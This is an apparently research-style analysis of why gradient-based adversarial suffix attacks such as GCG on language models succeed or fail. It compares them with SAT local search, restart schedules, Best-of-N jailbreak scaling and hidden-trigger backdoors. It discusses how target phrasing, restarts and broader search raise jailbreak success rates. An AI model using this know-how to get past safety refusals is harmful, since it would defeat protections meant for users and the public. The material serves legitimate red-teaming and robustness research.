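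With up to 256,000 replies per request, even a good judge will make mistakes. A judge that wrongly passed one reply in 10,000 would produce about 26 false successes per request on Llama-2 (own calculation). These are far too few to explain an average of 12,300, but they could account for some of the requests where successes were scarce. Successful suffixes still appear to be fairly common in the region a search passes through, which random sampling of the whole space could not reveal. Many runs that appeared to have failed had passed through successful suffixes without stopping.

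The loss remains a useful guide on average. Liao and Sun note that suffixes with a lower loss were more likely to work. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025), which uses language models to rewrite whole prompts, found that successful attempts started and ended with lower losses than failed ones.

The mismatch between loss and success can grow when one suffix has to work for many requests. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) notes that a request still adds to the average loss after the attack on it has succeeded. Suppose a suffix already works for a limerick about a lighthouse, at a loss of 0.6, but fails for one about a teapot, at a loss of 1.5. A swap that lowers the first loss by 0.4 and raises the second by 0.1 improves the average but brings the search no closer to success on the teapot. The paper's method concentrates the score on the requests that are still failing and searches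 more broadly instead of always continuing from a single best suffix. The paper reports higher success rates in less time.

A different mismatch arises after the target phrase. The probability of the phrase is a sum over everything the model might write next:

$$p(\text{phrase}) = p(\text{phrase, then compliance}) + p(\text{phrase, then anything else}).$$

A swap that raises either term lowers the loss. Suppose the loss is 0.1, so the target phrase has a probability of about 0.90, and the model complies one time in ten after producing it. The suffix then succeeds about 9% of the time, and lowering the loss to zero would raise this only to 10%. Zhu and colleagues call such a target misspecified. This is consistent with their hand-labelled replies, in which more than 80% of attacks failed even at low losses.

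Zhu and colleagues distinguish a trapped search from one with an overconstrained target, which is needlessly hard for the model to produce. On Llama-3, changing "Sure, here" to "Here" at the start of the target led to lower final losses and more successes. A search can therefore look trapped when the difficulty comes from its target.

Searching harder helps show whether an attack fails because the score it optimizes is bad or because the search is weak. When Zhu and colleagues gave GCG longer suffixes, which make the optimization more powerful, success rose with their new targets but not with the standard ones.

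Under some defences, lowering the loss further does not make an attack succeed. *Snare* (2026) describes a training method that helps keep the loss high during a long search. An attack adapted to this defence continued to lower the loss when given more steps, but its success rate stayed at 0%.

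## Restarts and the time a search takes

When a run stops making progress, the attacker can continue it or start again from a new suffix. Starting again is worthwhile only if a new run is more likely to succeed than the old one. Published success rates seldom show whether it is, because most come from a single run on each request. They therefore provide little evidence about the fifth premise of the landscape account, that restarts recover most failed runs.

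### What a 40% success rate can mean

Suppose each run on a request succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the other runs. One run fails with probability $1-p$, so $k$ runs all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

In this formula, $p$ applies to a single request, whereas a published success rate is an average over many requests. The table compares two invented sets of requests, each with an average success rate of 40% (own calculation).

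| Runs per request | Every request has *p* = 0.4 | Half have *p* = 0.8, half have *p* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 48% |
| 5 | 92% | just under 50% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | just under 50% |

In the second set, no number of runs gets past 50%. Whenever requests differ in difficulty, using the average rate in the formula overstates how much restarts can help.

A second run on each request would usually tell these two sets apart. Among requests where the first run failed, the second run would succeed 40% of the time in the first set and 13% in the second set (own calculation). If a model samples its replies at random, $p$ is never exactly zero, because every reply has some probability, but a $p$ of 2^-100 is zero for practical purposes.

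### Run-time distributions

The chance that a run succeeds also depends on how long it lasts. If $T$ is the number of steps a run needs, its run-time distribution is the function

$$F(t) = \Pr(T \le t),$$

which gives the chance of success within $t$ steps, for every $t$. To measure it, researchers run the same search many times on the same problem, without restarts, and record when each run succeeds. Keeping to one problem separates the luck of the search from differences between problems.

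The distribution determines whether restarts save time. Let $\mu$ be the average length of a run that never restarts, and let $m(t)$ be the average number of further steps needed by runs that have not succeeded after $t$ steps. Then

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[\min(T,t)] + \Pr(T>t)\,m(t).$$

If a search restarts every $t$ steps, each attempt takes $\mathbb{E}[\min(T,t)]$ steps on average, and the search needs $1/\Pr(T \le t)$ attempts on average. The average total is the product of the two, which is smaller than $\mu$ exactly when $m(t) > \mu$ (own derivation). Restarting after $t$ steps therefore saves time if a run that hasn't succeeded by then needs more additional steps, on average, than a new run.

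### When restarts make no difference

Some searches have no memory, in the sense that the chance of success in the next 100 steps is the same however long the run has lasted. The run-time distribution is then exponential. If the median is $M$ steps,

$$F(t) = 1 - 2^{-t/M}.$$

With a median of 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one success is 97% for either one run of 5,000 steps or five runs of 1,000 steps each (own calculation). Restarts make no difference here because $m(t)$ always equals $\mu$.

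Hoos and Stützle (1999), in *Towards a Characterisation of the Behaviour of Stochastic Local Search Algorithms*, found that WalkSAT's run times are close to exponentially distributed on hard formulas. WalkSAT, also called WSAT, picks a violated clause at random and flips one of its variables. A noise setting controls how often it chooses that variable at random instead of choosing the one that does the least damage. With noise near its best value, Hoos and Stützle ran WalkSAT 1,000 times on each of 1,000 solvable formulas with 100 variables and 430 clauses. On the hardest formula, which took a median of about 61,000 flips, the run-time distribution passed a statistical test for being exponential. Most easy formulas failed the test, probably because a run has almost no chance of success during its initial climb, which makes up much of the run on easy formulas.

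Blind random sampling also produces an exponential distribution. On the hardest formula, WalkSAT took as long as blind sampling would if one assignment in 88,000 were a solution (own calculation), although the formula has about 10^30 assignments. Hoos and Stützle suggest that such a search may in effect be sampling at random from a much smaller space.

The initial climb makes very short runs wasteful, probably in token search too. Suppose a run cannot succeed in its first 100 steps and is memoryless afterwards, with a median of 200 further steps to success. One run of 500 steps then succeeds 75% of the time, at least one of two 250-step runs succeeds 65% of the time, and five runs of 100 steps never succeed (own calculation).

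Restarts did help when Hoos and Stützle set the noise too low. On one hard formula, a low-noise search was more likely than a well-tuned one to succeed early, but its progress then slowed. With restarts at the right interval, it beat the well-tuned search. Its performance depended heavily on that interval, while the well-tuned search did about equally well with almost any interval.

### Traps that some runs fall into

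A small but significant number of hard formulas do not fit the exponential pattern even at good noise settings. *A Mixture-Model for the Behaviour of SLS Algorithms for SAT* (Hoos, 2002) showed that their run-time distributions closely match a mixture of two exponentials, one fast and one slow. Formulas with a single solution showed the same pattern, so it could not be explained just by some solutions being easier to reach than others. Hoos therefore looked for traps, which are regions that attract the search but contain no solution.

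To test this, Hoos built formulas with a known trap. The construction joined two easy formulas, each with one solution, through a new variable that switches between them. An extra clause then ruled out one of the two solutions without changing the score of any other assignment. The search was still drawn toward the missing solution, and the combined formula was far harder than either of its parts. In one case, the fitted distribution for GSAT with random moves was

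$$F(t) = 0.49\,(1-2^{-t/3{,}700}) + 0.51\,(1-2^{-t/5{,}000{,}000}).$$

About half the runs succeeded quickly, and the rest took millions of steps. Without restarts, a run takes about 3.7 million steps on average. Restarting every 10,000 steps would cut the average to about 17,600, because a run that has lasted that long is probably stuck in the trap (own calculation).

Hoos also reproduced the ordinary exponential pattern with a simple model. The search moves along a chain of 20 states, and each step takes it one state closer to the solution or one state farther away. When the chance of moving closer was 51%, the median run took about 180 steps. At 42%, it took about 8,000. A small change in how reliably the score points toward a solution can therefore greatly change the running time. Adding a second branch that ends in a trap produced the same mixtures as the irregular formulas.

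Whether restarts help can depend on the starting point. On one irregular formula with 50 variables, Hoos tested three starting assignments, using the same one for every run in a test. With two of them, the distribution was still a mixture, so the random choices during a run affected whether it fell into the trap. With the third, which differed from one of the solutions in every variable, the mixture disappeared and nearly all runs were slow, so restarting from there would not have helped. Token searches often start every run from the same filler text, so restarts that change only the later random choices may keep leading to the same trap.

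Nobody appears to have published the run-time distribution of a token search on a single request. Without it, the gradual slowing of GCG's loss cannot show whether restarts would help, because a memoryless search could produce the same average curve as one in which half the runs are trapped.

### Heavy and long tails

Restarts help most when a few runs take extraordinarily long. Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000), in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, studied backtracking programs, which set variables one at a time and undo their choices when they reach a contradiction. On one problem, filling in a partly completed Latin square, half the runs finished after at most one backtrack, but 0.5% had not finished after 100,000. Such distributions are heavy-tailed, meaning that

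$$\Pr(T > t) \approx C\,t^{-\alpha}, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 2.$$

If $\alpha$ is at most 1, the formula gives an infinite average. Gomes and colleagues estimated values between 0.1 and 0.7 for the problems they analysed. (In reality the average is finite, because a backtracking program eventually runs out of assignments to try.)

On a larger Latin square, a search limited to 300 backtracks failed about 70% of the time, but only about 0.01% of the time if it restarted after every four. Gomes and colleagues also proved that restarts at a fixed interval always remove a heavy tail. If each attempt lasts at most $c$ steps,

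$$\Pr(\text{total} > s) \le \Pr(T>c)^{\lfloor s/c \rfloor},$$

which falls exponentially as $s$ grows. The interval still has to suit the problem. On a planning problem about moving packages by truck and plane, the average cost was 1,861 backtracks with a restart every 16, but 5,509 with a restart every eight and 13,456 with one every 250.

WalkSAT showed no heavy tail on the same planning problem. Gomes and colleagues attribute the heavy tails in backtracking to bad early choices, which can commit the program to a huge set of assignments that contains no solution. GCG can change any token at any step, so this cause should not apply to it, and restarts are unlikely to help it as much as they help backtracking.

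If the run-time distribution is known, the best strategy is to restart at one fixed interval. For unknown distributions, Luby and colleagues designed a schedule in which every run length is a power of two, and each completed pair of runs of one length leads to a run of twice that length:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

These first 15 runs take 32 units of time, eight for each of the four lengths (own calculation), so the schedule spreads its time evenly over short and long runs. It has a theoretical guarantee, but Gomes and colleagues found that it often took too long in practice to reach a good run length.

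Lorenz and Wörz (2022), in *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms*, extended the case for restarts to a broader class of distributions. A distribution is long-tailed if, for every fixed $y$,

$$\frac{\Pr(T > t+y)}{\Pr(T > t)} \to 1 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

A run that has already lasted very long is then almost certain to last another $y$ steps. Lorenz and Wörz proved that, under mild conditions, some restart interval always lowers the average time for such a distribution, because the chance of success per step eventually falls so low that an old run has longer to go than a new one. Restarts can also save a great deal of time with Hoos's mixtures, which are not long-tailed because a trapped run keeps a small, constant chance of escape.

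To study whether local search on SAT has long-tailed running times, Lorenz and Wörz made 5,000 versions of each formula by adding random clauses that follow logically from it. These clauses leave the solutions unchanged but alter the scores of other assignments, and so the landscape. For most formulas, a long-tailed lognormal distribution described well how the average running time varied between versions. This long tail comes from changing the landscape, not from repeating the same search on one formula. Lorenz and Wörz conjecture from their results that restarts help if each one also draws a new version of the formula. A token search could change its landscape in a similar way by restarting with a different target phrase.

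### A proof that depends on restarts

Restarts are essential to a well-known guarantee for 3-SAT. Schöning's algorithm, as Lorenz and Wörz describe it, starts from a random assignment, then repeatedly picks a violated clause at random and flips one of its variables at random. After a set number of flips, it starts again.

To see why this works, compare the current assignment with any fixed solution. The solution satisfies the violated clause, so it must give at least one of the clause's three variables a different value. A random flip therefore moves closer to the solution with a probability of at least 1/3. In the worst case the probability is exactly 1/3, and a walk that starts $j$ flips away has a chance of about $(1/2)^j$ of ever arriving. A random assignment of $n$ variables is $j$ flips away with probability $\binom{n}{j}/2^n$, so the chance that a run succeeds is at least about

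$$\sum_{j=0}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\frac{1}{2^n}\left(\frac12\right)^j = \left(\frac34\right)^n.$$

Schöning showed that runs of $3n$ flips are long enough for this, apart from minor factors, so about $(4/3)^n$ runs are enough on average. With 100 variables, that is about 3 × 10^12 runs, compared with about 10^30 possible assignments (own calculation).

In the worst case, a single long run would do much worse than repeated restarts. Two flips out of three lead away from the solution, so the walk drifts toward an assignment with every variable wrong, from which its chance of success is only about $(1/2)^n$. A restart returns it to a random assignment, with about half the variables wrong. Most of the chance of success comes from starts that happen to have only about a third wrong (own calculation).

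Token search has no comparable guarantee, because the target loss doesn't narrow the choice to three changes, one of which must be right. A random swap moves a suffix closer to a given successful suffix at most about once in 32,000 tries (own calculation). The search has to use the loss and its gradient to choose swaps, and either can point the wrong way.

### Many short runs or one long run

*Breadth Beats Depth* (September 2026) provides the most direct evidence on restarts in token search. Its method makes many short runs, continues the most promising ones and returns the best suffix found. The paper compares this with one long GCG run of the same total number of steps. Both methods optimized a single suffix on Llama-2-7B to work on many requests. On 200 test requests to that model, the suffix succeeded 78.7% of the time with the short runs and 43.7% with the long one.

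However, the method also replaces the average loss with a different rule for ranking suffixes. The rule ranks them first by how many training requests have a low loss, and then by a combination of the average loss and the loss on the hardest requests. The researchers also tested versions that used this rule only to choose which runs to continue, or only to choose the final suffix, and used the average loss for the rest. They repeated the comparison with two variants of GCG, one that can change several tokens at once and one that puts fewer constraints on the target text.

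| | GCG | Several tokens at once | Fewer target constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long run | 43.7% | 29.8% | 64.3% |
| Short runs, new rule for continuing | 55.0% | 51.8% | 76.8% |
| Short runs, new rule for the final choice | 65.2% | 57.0% | 62.8% |
| Short runs, new rule for both | 78.7% | 66.8% | 82.7% |

No version combined short runs with the old rule for both choices, so the effect of breadth alone is unknown. But if using the new rule for one of the choices does no harm, breadth alone would do no better than the weaker of the two partial versions. It would explain at most 11 of the 35 points gained with GCG, at most 22 of the 37 with the second search, and none of the 18 with the third (own calculation).

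The paper also varied the number of initial runs while keeping the total number of steps fixed. Several initial runs gave better transfer to other models than one did, but too many made it worse. This supports breadth combined with the new rule, because a rule for choosing between runs is of little use when there is only one. A fairer test of breadth would also apply the rule to suffixes saved during the long run. Liao and Sun found that failed runs had often passed through successful suffixes, so some of the gain may come from having more suffixes to choose from.

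Other details are reasons for caution. The search time fell from 471 to 195 minutes with the same number of steps, which is hard to explain unless some runs ran in parallel. The test prompt included an instruction on how to begin the reply, so the rates are not comparable with those for plain GCG. In a second set of experiments, with suffixes optimized on a different model, GCG's rate rose from 70.5% to 81.0%, but the standard deviations in that table are placeholders, according to its caption.

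### Repeated sampling without local search

If runs become so short that each tests only its starting point, local search reduces to drawing candidates at random until one works. The number of tries then depends only on how common successful candidates are, not on which candidates are neighbours or whether their scores are related.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested an attack of this kind that makes small random changes to the spelling and capitalization of a request, samples a reply and repeats until a judge finds a harmful one. The attack needs no gradients or probabilities. Within 10,000 tries per request, it succeeded on 89% of 159 HarmBench requests for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet each request once, unchanged, worked for only 0.6% of them. The researchers checked by hand every reply the judge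 had flagged.

This attack's success depends partly on chance, both in the wording of the request and in the sampling of the reply. When Hughes and colleagues sampled new replies to a wording that had already worked, only about 20% were harmful. With 500 tries on three models, changing the wording also raised the success rate to between 3.5 and 22 times that of repeating the original request.

These results show that, at least on those models, successful variants of a request can be common enough to find by blind sampling. They are weak evidence of how common successful suffixes are, because random misspellings of a request are very different from random strings of tokens.

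### How success grows with the number of tries

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate after $N$ tries roughly followed a power law,

$$-\log(\text{success rate}) = a N^{-b}.$$

For example, attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 41% of requests after 100 tries and 78% after 10,000, which gives $b \approx 0.28$. Each tenfold increase in tries divides the left-hand side by about 1.9, and a million tries would succeed on about 93% of requests (own calculation). For text attacks, fits to the first 1,000 tries predicted the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

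For a single request, the probability of failure falls exponentially, as $(1-p)^N$. The average failure rate falls more slowly because requests differ in difficulty. The easy ones succeed early, so the average depends increasingly on the hard ones. If the density of $p$ near zero is proportional to $p^{b-1}$, the average failure rate falls as a power law, $N^{-b}$, even though the failure rate for each request falls exponentially.

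Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan reported in 2026 that the power law gives way to an exponential when $N$ is large. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both parts of this account. Biroli borrows from the physics of glasses, where a trap is a state that a system leaves only by crossing a random energy barrier. (It is not a local minimum of the target loss.) For request $b$ and variation $a$, the chance of an unsafe reply is

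$$p_{b,a} = \min\!\left(1,\; e^{-\alpha_b - \eta_{b,a}/T}\right).$$

Here $\alpha_b$ is a fixed barrier for the request, $\eta_{b,a}$ is a random barrier that changes with each variation, and $T$ is the temperature at which the model samples its replies. If $\alpha_b$ is 2, $\eta_{b,a}$ is 3 and $T$ is 1, the chance is $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%. For another variation with a random barrier of 0.5, it would be about 8% (own calculation). Five numbers describe how the barriers vary across requests, and Biroli fits them separately for each model.

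In this trap model, extremely hard requests are rarer than a power law requires, so the average failure rate falls faster and faster and the exponent never settles. In tests with Qwen2.5-3B, the measured exponent rose from about 0.1 after two tries to above 2 after several hundred. Some of this rise occurs because Biroli tracks the failure rate while Hughes and colleagues track the logarithm of the success rate, and the two are close only when failures are rare. But under the formula from Hughes and colleagues, the exponent of the failure rate would level off at $b$, so this difference cannot explain a value above 2. Their forecasts were also too low for models on which the attack eventually did very well, as expected if the exponent rises.

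Biroli attributes the exponential crossover to the limited number of test requests. Once every request but the hardest has almost certainly succeeded at least once, the average failure rate over $P$ requests is about

$$\frac{(1-p_{\min})^N}{P},$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the success probability of the hardest request. This is exponential whatever the other requests are like. To check the explanation, Biroli repeated the analysis on random subsets of the requests, and the crossover came later as the subsets grew. The analysis shows that a finite test set can produce a crossover, but it does not rule out another cause in the data of Halder and colleagues.

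The trap model, fitted to at most 100 variations per request, also predicted failure rates at up to 10,000 variations more accurately than a power law did. However, most of these experiments added random noise to the input tokens' vectors, and only some changed the text itself. The main judge was also very lenient. People who checked a sample of the replies it flagged considered only 14% harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. The crossover appeared with the lenient judge, but with the stricter one, Biroli expected it only after about 20,000 tries, beyond the range of the experiment. The trap model still predicted well with the stricter judge, but the clearest example of a crossover comes mostly from replies that were not harmful.

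Biroli states that the trap model does not describe iterative attacks such as GCG. The model assumes that every variation is an independent draw, whereas each GCG candidate depends on the ones before it. But complete GCG runs from new random starting points would be independent, so the same averaging applies if each run counts as one try. Success plotted against the number of restarts could then look like a power law even though every request has a fixed chance of success per run. The curve would become exponential once only the hardest request was left.

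## When local search fails in theory

Restarts help when a run fails through bad luck, but not when the landscape makes every run fail. Theorists have described several properties of landscapes that can cause this. The best-understood cases come from satisfiability and related problems, where researchers can choose the landscape and then prove or measure how a search behaves on it.

### No solutions, or only one

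The simplest obstacle to local search is that no solution exists. In K-SAT, every clause has K parts, and *The Overlap Gap Property* (Gamarnik, 2021) gives the satisfiability threshold for large K as about $2^K \ln 2$ clauses per variable. Above it, large random formulas almost never have a solution, and a local search runs until someone stops it. A request would have this property if every suffix of the chosen length failed. Only a proof could establish that, because nobody can test $2^{299}$ suffixes.

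Having very few solutions also makes a search harder, but less so than one might expect. In *Single-solution Random 3-SAT Instances*, Žnidarič generated random formulas with three clauses per variable and kept those with exactly one solution. These are so rare that finding 1,000 with 40 variables required solving about 10 billion formulas. For one of the local searches tested, the number of flips grew roughly as $11 \times 2^{0.18n}$ on these formulas, where $n$ is the number of variables, compared with roughly $0.09\,n^2$ on ordinary satisfiable formulas near the threshold.

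With 40 variables, these fits give about 1,600 flips for a single-solution formula and 140 for an ordinary one. Blind sampling would need about a trillion tries to find the single solution (own calculations), so the score still guided the search well. Exponential growth would eventually make large formulas impractical to solve, but 40 variables are too few to be confident of the growth rate.

The number of solutions doesn't fully explain how hard a formula is. Formulas became easier as Žnidarič added clauses, even though each still had exactly one solution. Žnidarič suggests that formulas with few clauses are hard because exponentially many assignments violate only one clause, and the score barely distinguishes them from the solution.

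### Scores unrelated to distance

A score can also stop showing how close a solution is. In the secret-phrase example, pass-or-fail scoring had this effect everywhere. Number partitioning, one of Gamarnik's main examples, is the task of dividing $N$ random numbers into two groups whose totals are as close as possible. Its score is finely graded and becomes uninformative only near the best solutions. The best division typically leaves a difference of about $\sqrt{N}\,2^{-N}$. The best fast algorithm that Gamarnik lists, from 1982, leaves a difference larger than this by a factor that grows exponentially with $N$.

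Suppose the numbers come from a standard normal distribution and a local search moves one number at a time to the other group. Each move changes the difference by twice the size of the number moved. With 100 numbers, the best division has a difference of about 10^-29, but the smallest number is typically about 0.01 in size, so every neighbour of the best division has a difference of at least about 0.02. About one random division in 500 has a difference that small (own calculations), so a neighbour's difference gives almost no sign that the best division is one move away.

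This example is hard only because it demands extreme precision. The score guides the search from a large difference to a small one and becomes uninformative only after that. An adversarial suffix can succeed well before its loss reaches zero, so a token search may never need to enter such a region.

### Scores that lead away from solutions

Scores can also be informative but misleading. WSAT takes longest on satisfiable 3-SAT formulas near the threshold, where backbones containing 75% to 95% of the variables quickly become common. On the harder of these formulas, the near-solutions WSAT finds early are far from any solution. Singer and colleagues looked for the cause in how the clauses fix the values of the backbone variables.

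Singer and colleagues call a formula backbone-fragile if removing a few random clauses greatly shrinks its backbone. In such a formula, an assignment that violates only those few clauses can differ from every solution in many variables. It still has a good score, so it attracts the search to a region far from any solution.

To test whether fragility causes difficulty, researchers took 500 formulas, each with 100 variables and 429 clauses. They removed clauses without changing the backbone until removing any other clause would shrink it. They measured fragility by deleting random clauses until the backbone had lost at least half its variables.

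| | Random deletions needed to halve the backbone (median) | Flips to solve (median) | Flips to solve (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original formulas | 13.0 | 1,450 | 5,175 |
| 40 clauses removed | 6.5 | 2,295 | 10,683 |
| 80 clauses removed | 2.9 | 4,154 | 24,313 |
| No more can go | 1.1 | 16,945 | 135,883 |

Removing clauses at random made the formulas easier, and so did removing clauses to shrink the backbone. The increase in the table therefore comes from keeping the backbone while making it fragile. As the explanation predicts, the clauses that WSAT most often left violated also contributed more than average to the backbone.

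Among ordinary formulas at this clause ratio with backbones of 90 variables, fragility accounted for only about 28% of the variation in difficulty on a logarithmic scale (own calculation). The formulas in the last row are artificial and probably very rare among random ones, and WSAT still solved them in every run. The misleading scores made the median search about 12 times longer, but it still examined only a tiny fraction of the 10^30 assignments. Singer and colleagues tested one algorithm on small formulas, so the effect on larger ones could be much greater.

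### When extra clauses help

In *Phase transition for Local Search on planted SAT*, Bulatov and Skvortsov (2008) proved that a local search certain to fail can become almost certain to succeed when clauses are added. They studied planted 3-SAT formulas, whose clauses are random except that a chosen assignment satisfies them all. Their search starts from a random assignment and repeatedly flips a variable picked at random from those whose flip would reduce the number of violated clauses. It stops when no such variable remains, and it does not restart.

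For very large formulas, this search almost always fails if the ratio of clauses to variables is below $\kappa \ln n$ for some $\kappa < 7/6$, and almost always succeeds if it is above $\kappa \ln n$ for some $\kappa > 7/6$. The proof of failure covers ratios down to any fixed constant. With a million variables, the boundary is at about 16 clauses per variable (own calculation). Above the boundary, the only local minima that are not solutions have almost every variable set opposite to the planted solution, and the search almost never reaches them.

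A rough calculation shows where the 7/6 comes from. Suppose all but a few variables match the planted solution. A wrong variable is under pressure to change from the clauses that only its correct value can satisfy. If there are $d$ clauses per variable, a variable has about $3d/7$ such clauses on average, and the chance that it has none is about $e^{-3d/7}$. The simplest trap is a linked pair of wrong variables, one with no such clause and one with a single such clause. Ignoring slowly growing factors, the expected number of these pairs is

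$$n\,e^{-6d/7},$$

which shrinks to zero when $d$ is above $(7/6)\ln n$ (own derivation).

Extra clauses help because each one agrees with the planted solution and so adds information about where it is. Safety training also adds constraints, but they need not agree with any particular successful suffix, so the theorem does not imply that such training makes attacks easier. The theorem also applies to an unusually strict search. In the simplest trap above, a single sideways move makes the solution reachable, so a search like GSAT, which allows such moves, could escape.

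### Solutions in distant clusters

A landscape may have many solutions that lie in separate clusters, with no way to get from one to another through good candidates. The overlap gap property is a precise version of this idea. Call a solution near-optimal if its loss is within $\mu$ of the lowest possible. A problem has the property if there are distances $\nu_1 < \nu_2$ such that any two near-optimal solutions $\sigma$ and $\tau$ satisfy

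$$d(\sigma,\tau) \le \nu_1 \quad\text{or}\quad d(\sigma,\tau) \ge \nu_2.$$

Two good solutions are then either close together or far apart, never in between. *Hardness of Random Optimization Problems for Boolean Circuits* (2020) defines a stronger form of this gap for a family of problems, in which it also holds between good solutions to different problems in the family.

This stronger form rules out stable algorithms, whose output changes little when the problem changes slightly. Gamarnik's argument runs as follows:

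1. Take a random problem, such as a K-SAT formula, and replace its random parts one at a time until nothing of the original remains.
2. Run the algorithm on every version and measure how far each answer is from the first one. The distance starts at zero. It must end at $\nu_2$ or more, because the last version is independent of the first and their good solutions are far apart.
3. If the algorithm is stable, each replacement moves its answer by less than $\nu_2 - \nu_1$, so the distance cannot jump over the gap.
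4. At some version the distance must therefore fall inside the gap, where no near-optimal solution exists. The algorithm has failed on that version.

The argument covers many methods, including algorithms that decide each variable from a small part of the problem, low-degree polynomial algorithms, some quantum algorithms, and Langevin dynamics (a noisy form of gradient descent) run for a limited time. *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (Gamarnik, 2025) reports that a version of the argument that compares several solutions at once gives a tight limit for K-SAT with large K. Stable algorithms stop working at about $2^K (\ln K)/K$ clauses per variable, far below the threshold at which solutions disappear.

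Clustering alone is not enough for such a proof. In what Gamarnik calls weak clustering, nearly all solutions lie in separate clusters, but an exponentially small share may lie between them, and an algorithm may find those exceptions. This seems to happen in the symmetric binary perceptron, a problem of choosing plus or minus signs so that many random sums all stay within fixed limits. Nearly every solution is isolated from the others no matter how few sums there are, yet algorithms can solve the problem when the number of sums is small enough.

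An overlap gap also doesn't prove that a problem is hard for every algorithm. Li and Schramm (2024) proved in *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* that finding the shortest path between two points in certain random networks has the property, although standard methods solve this problem quickly. After a small change to the network, the new shortest path tends to be either identical to the old one or almost entirely different, so an algorithm that finds it must be unstable.

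Whether local search succeeds also depends on how one states the problem. Koehler and Shin (2025), in *Overlap Analysis of the Shortest Path Problem*, compared searching for a single path with searching for a tree that contains shortest paths from one point to all the others. Both versions give the shortest path, but local search can handle only the tree version. That version has no overlap gap, and their analysis correctly predicts that local search succeeds on it. An attacker who meets a hard landscape might likewise find an easier one by changing the target phrase or the allowed moves.

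These theorems do not yet apply to token search. They concern random families of problems, whereas a trained model is one highly structured object. GCG may also be unstable, because a tiny change in the losses can change which swap it picks and so the rest of the run. One could still look for a gap by starting from a successful suffix and searching for others that differ from it in exactly 1 token, then exactly 2, and so on up to 20. If the search kept failing only at intermediate distances, that would suggest a gap but not prove one. A wide gap seems unlikely for Llama-2 and Vicuna, because Liao and Sun found thousands of successful suffixes along single GCG runs, though they did not report the distances between them.

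### Locks that a search cannot open

Cryptography can be used to build a hard landscape on purpose. A one-way function is easy to compute, but finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible. Suppose a program writes a limerick only if such a function turns the suffix into a particular 256-bit string. Checking a suffix is quick. If the function's outputs look random, about 2^43 (roughly nine trillion) of the 2^299 possible 20-token suffixes will work, but blind sampling would still need about 2^256 tries to find one (own calculations).

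Local search would still fail if the program also showed how many of the 256 bits are correct. Changing one token scrambles the whole output, so the neighbours of a suffix with 160 correct bits typically have only about 128, as random suffixes do. After as many evaluations as a 500-step GCG run, the best suffix would have about 164 correct bits (own calculations). The landscape has many solutions, large neighbourhoods and a score with many levels, and the search fails only because the scores of neighbouring suffixes are unrelated.

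SAT can express such problems too. Žnidarič mentions earlier work that turns factoring (recovering the numbers that were multiplied together) into 3-SAT formulas with one solution. For some cryptographic problems, a fast method for random cases would also yield one for the hardest cases, a guarantee that ordinary random SAT lacks. Gamarnik's example is finding the shortest vector in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. All of this rests on assumptions, since nobody has proved that one-way functions exist.

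Researchers have built models with hidden triggers, which are secret inputs that change the model's behaviour and that others cannot feasibly find. Local search can therefore fail on a neural network even when the attacker can read every weight. The attacker can see the function that checks for the trigger and the output it must produce, but cannot feasibly work out an input that produces that output.

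A refusal is harder to protect in this way because the designer does not control all the ways an attack can succeed. The designer of a hidden trigger adds one new behaviour and chooses the only condition that activates it. In an ordinary refusal, however, the model already has the ability to give the answer, and an attack succeeds with any text that leads it to do so. To prevent this, the designer would have to make that ability unavailable without the key, while keeping the related abilities that harmless requests need. The cryptographic construction does not show how to do that.

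### Does usefulness make a model searchable?

Perhaps any model useful enough to be worth attacking must have a searchable loss landscape. A helpful model has to give similar answers to similar requests, since people make typing errors and word the same request differently. This seems to guarantee that neighbouring suffixes have related losses. The model also has to follow many kinds of instruction, including ones that come late in a prompt, which seems to guarantee that some suffixes can change the answer.

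Local search can fail even when a model gives similar answers to similar inputs. If a model completely ignored meaningless text, every meaningless suffix would produce the same loss, and the search would have no slope to follow. A real model would probably still respond slightly differently to different suffixes, and a search could exploit these differences if they pointed in a consistent direction, but a model can be useful even if they don't.

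A useful model must also react sharply to some small changes, since adding "not" to an instruction can reverse its meaning. Users mainly need the model to treat inputs with similar meanings alike, so that replacing a word with a synonym changes almost nothing. The neighbouring suffixes that GCG compares differ by one arbitrary token, so a model could treat paraphrases alike and still have a rugged landscape among strings of nonsense.

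The requirement to follow varied instructions is a stronger reason to expect successful suffixes. Suppose a model writes limericks only for birthdays. If it refuses a request, the user can add that the limerick is for a birthday, and the model should then comply. Some successful suffixes therefore have to exist, and text that only hints at a birthday may make compliance somewhat more likely. A search could use that partial progress, and it might find meaningless tokens that have the same effect inside the model. This problem is hard to avoid wherever context should change the answer. But if the model should refuse a request in every context, it can be useful without any successful suffix for that request.

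The objection is therefore a reason to expect useful models to have searchable landscapes, but it doesn't prove that all of them do. Eddoubi and colleagues found widely varying success rates, but they did not measure how useful each model was, so their results can't settle the question. A better test would be to train several versions of one model to refuse in different ways, then compare how well each version handles harmless requests and how closely the losses of neighbouring suffixes are related.

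### A theorem about misaligning prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that if training makes an undesired behaviour rare but does not remove it, some prompt can still bring it out. If this held for refusals, no model of this kind could be safe simply because successful prompts did not exist. Their proof depends on four assumptions:

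- The model's distribution over text is a mixture, $P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$, of a badly behaved component with weight $\alpha > 0$ and a well-behaved one.
- The bad component stays bad after every prompt. On a scale from −1 to 1 that rates single sentences, its average score is never above some negative number $\gamma$.
- The components remain distinguishable. However much text one has already drawn from the bad component, its next sentence favours that component over the good one by more than $\beta$ on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.
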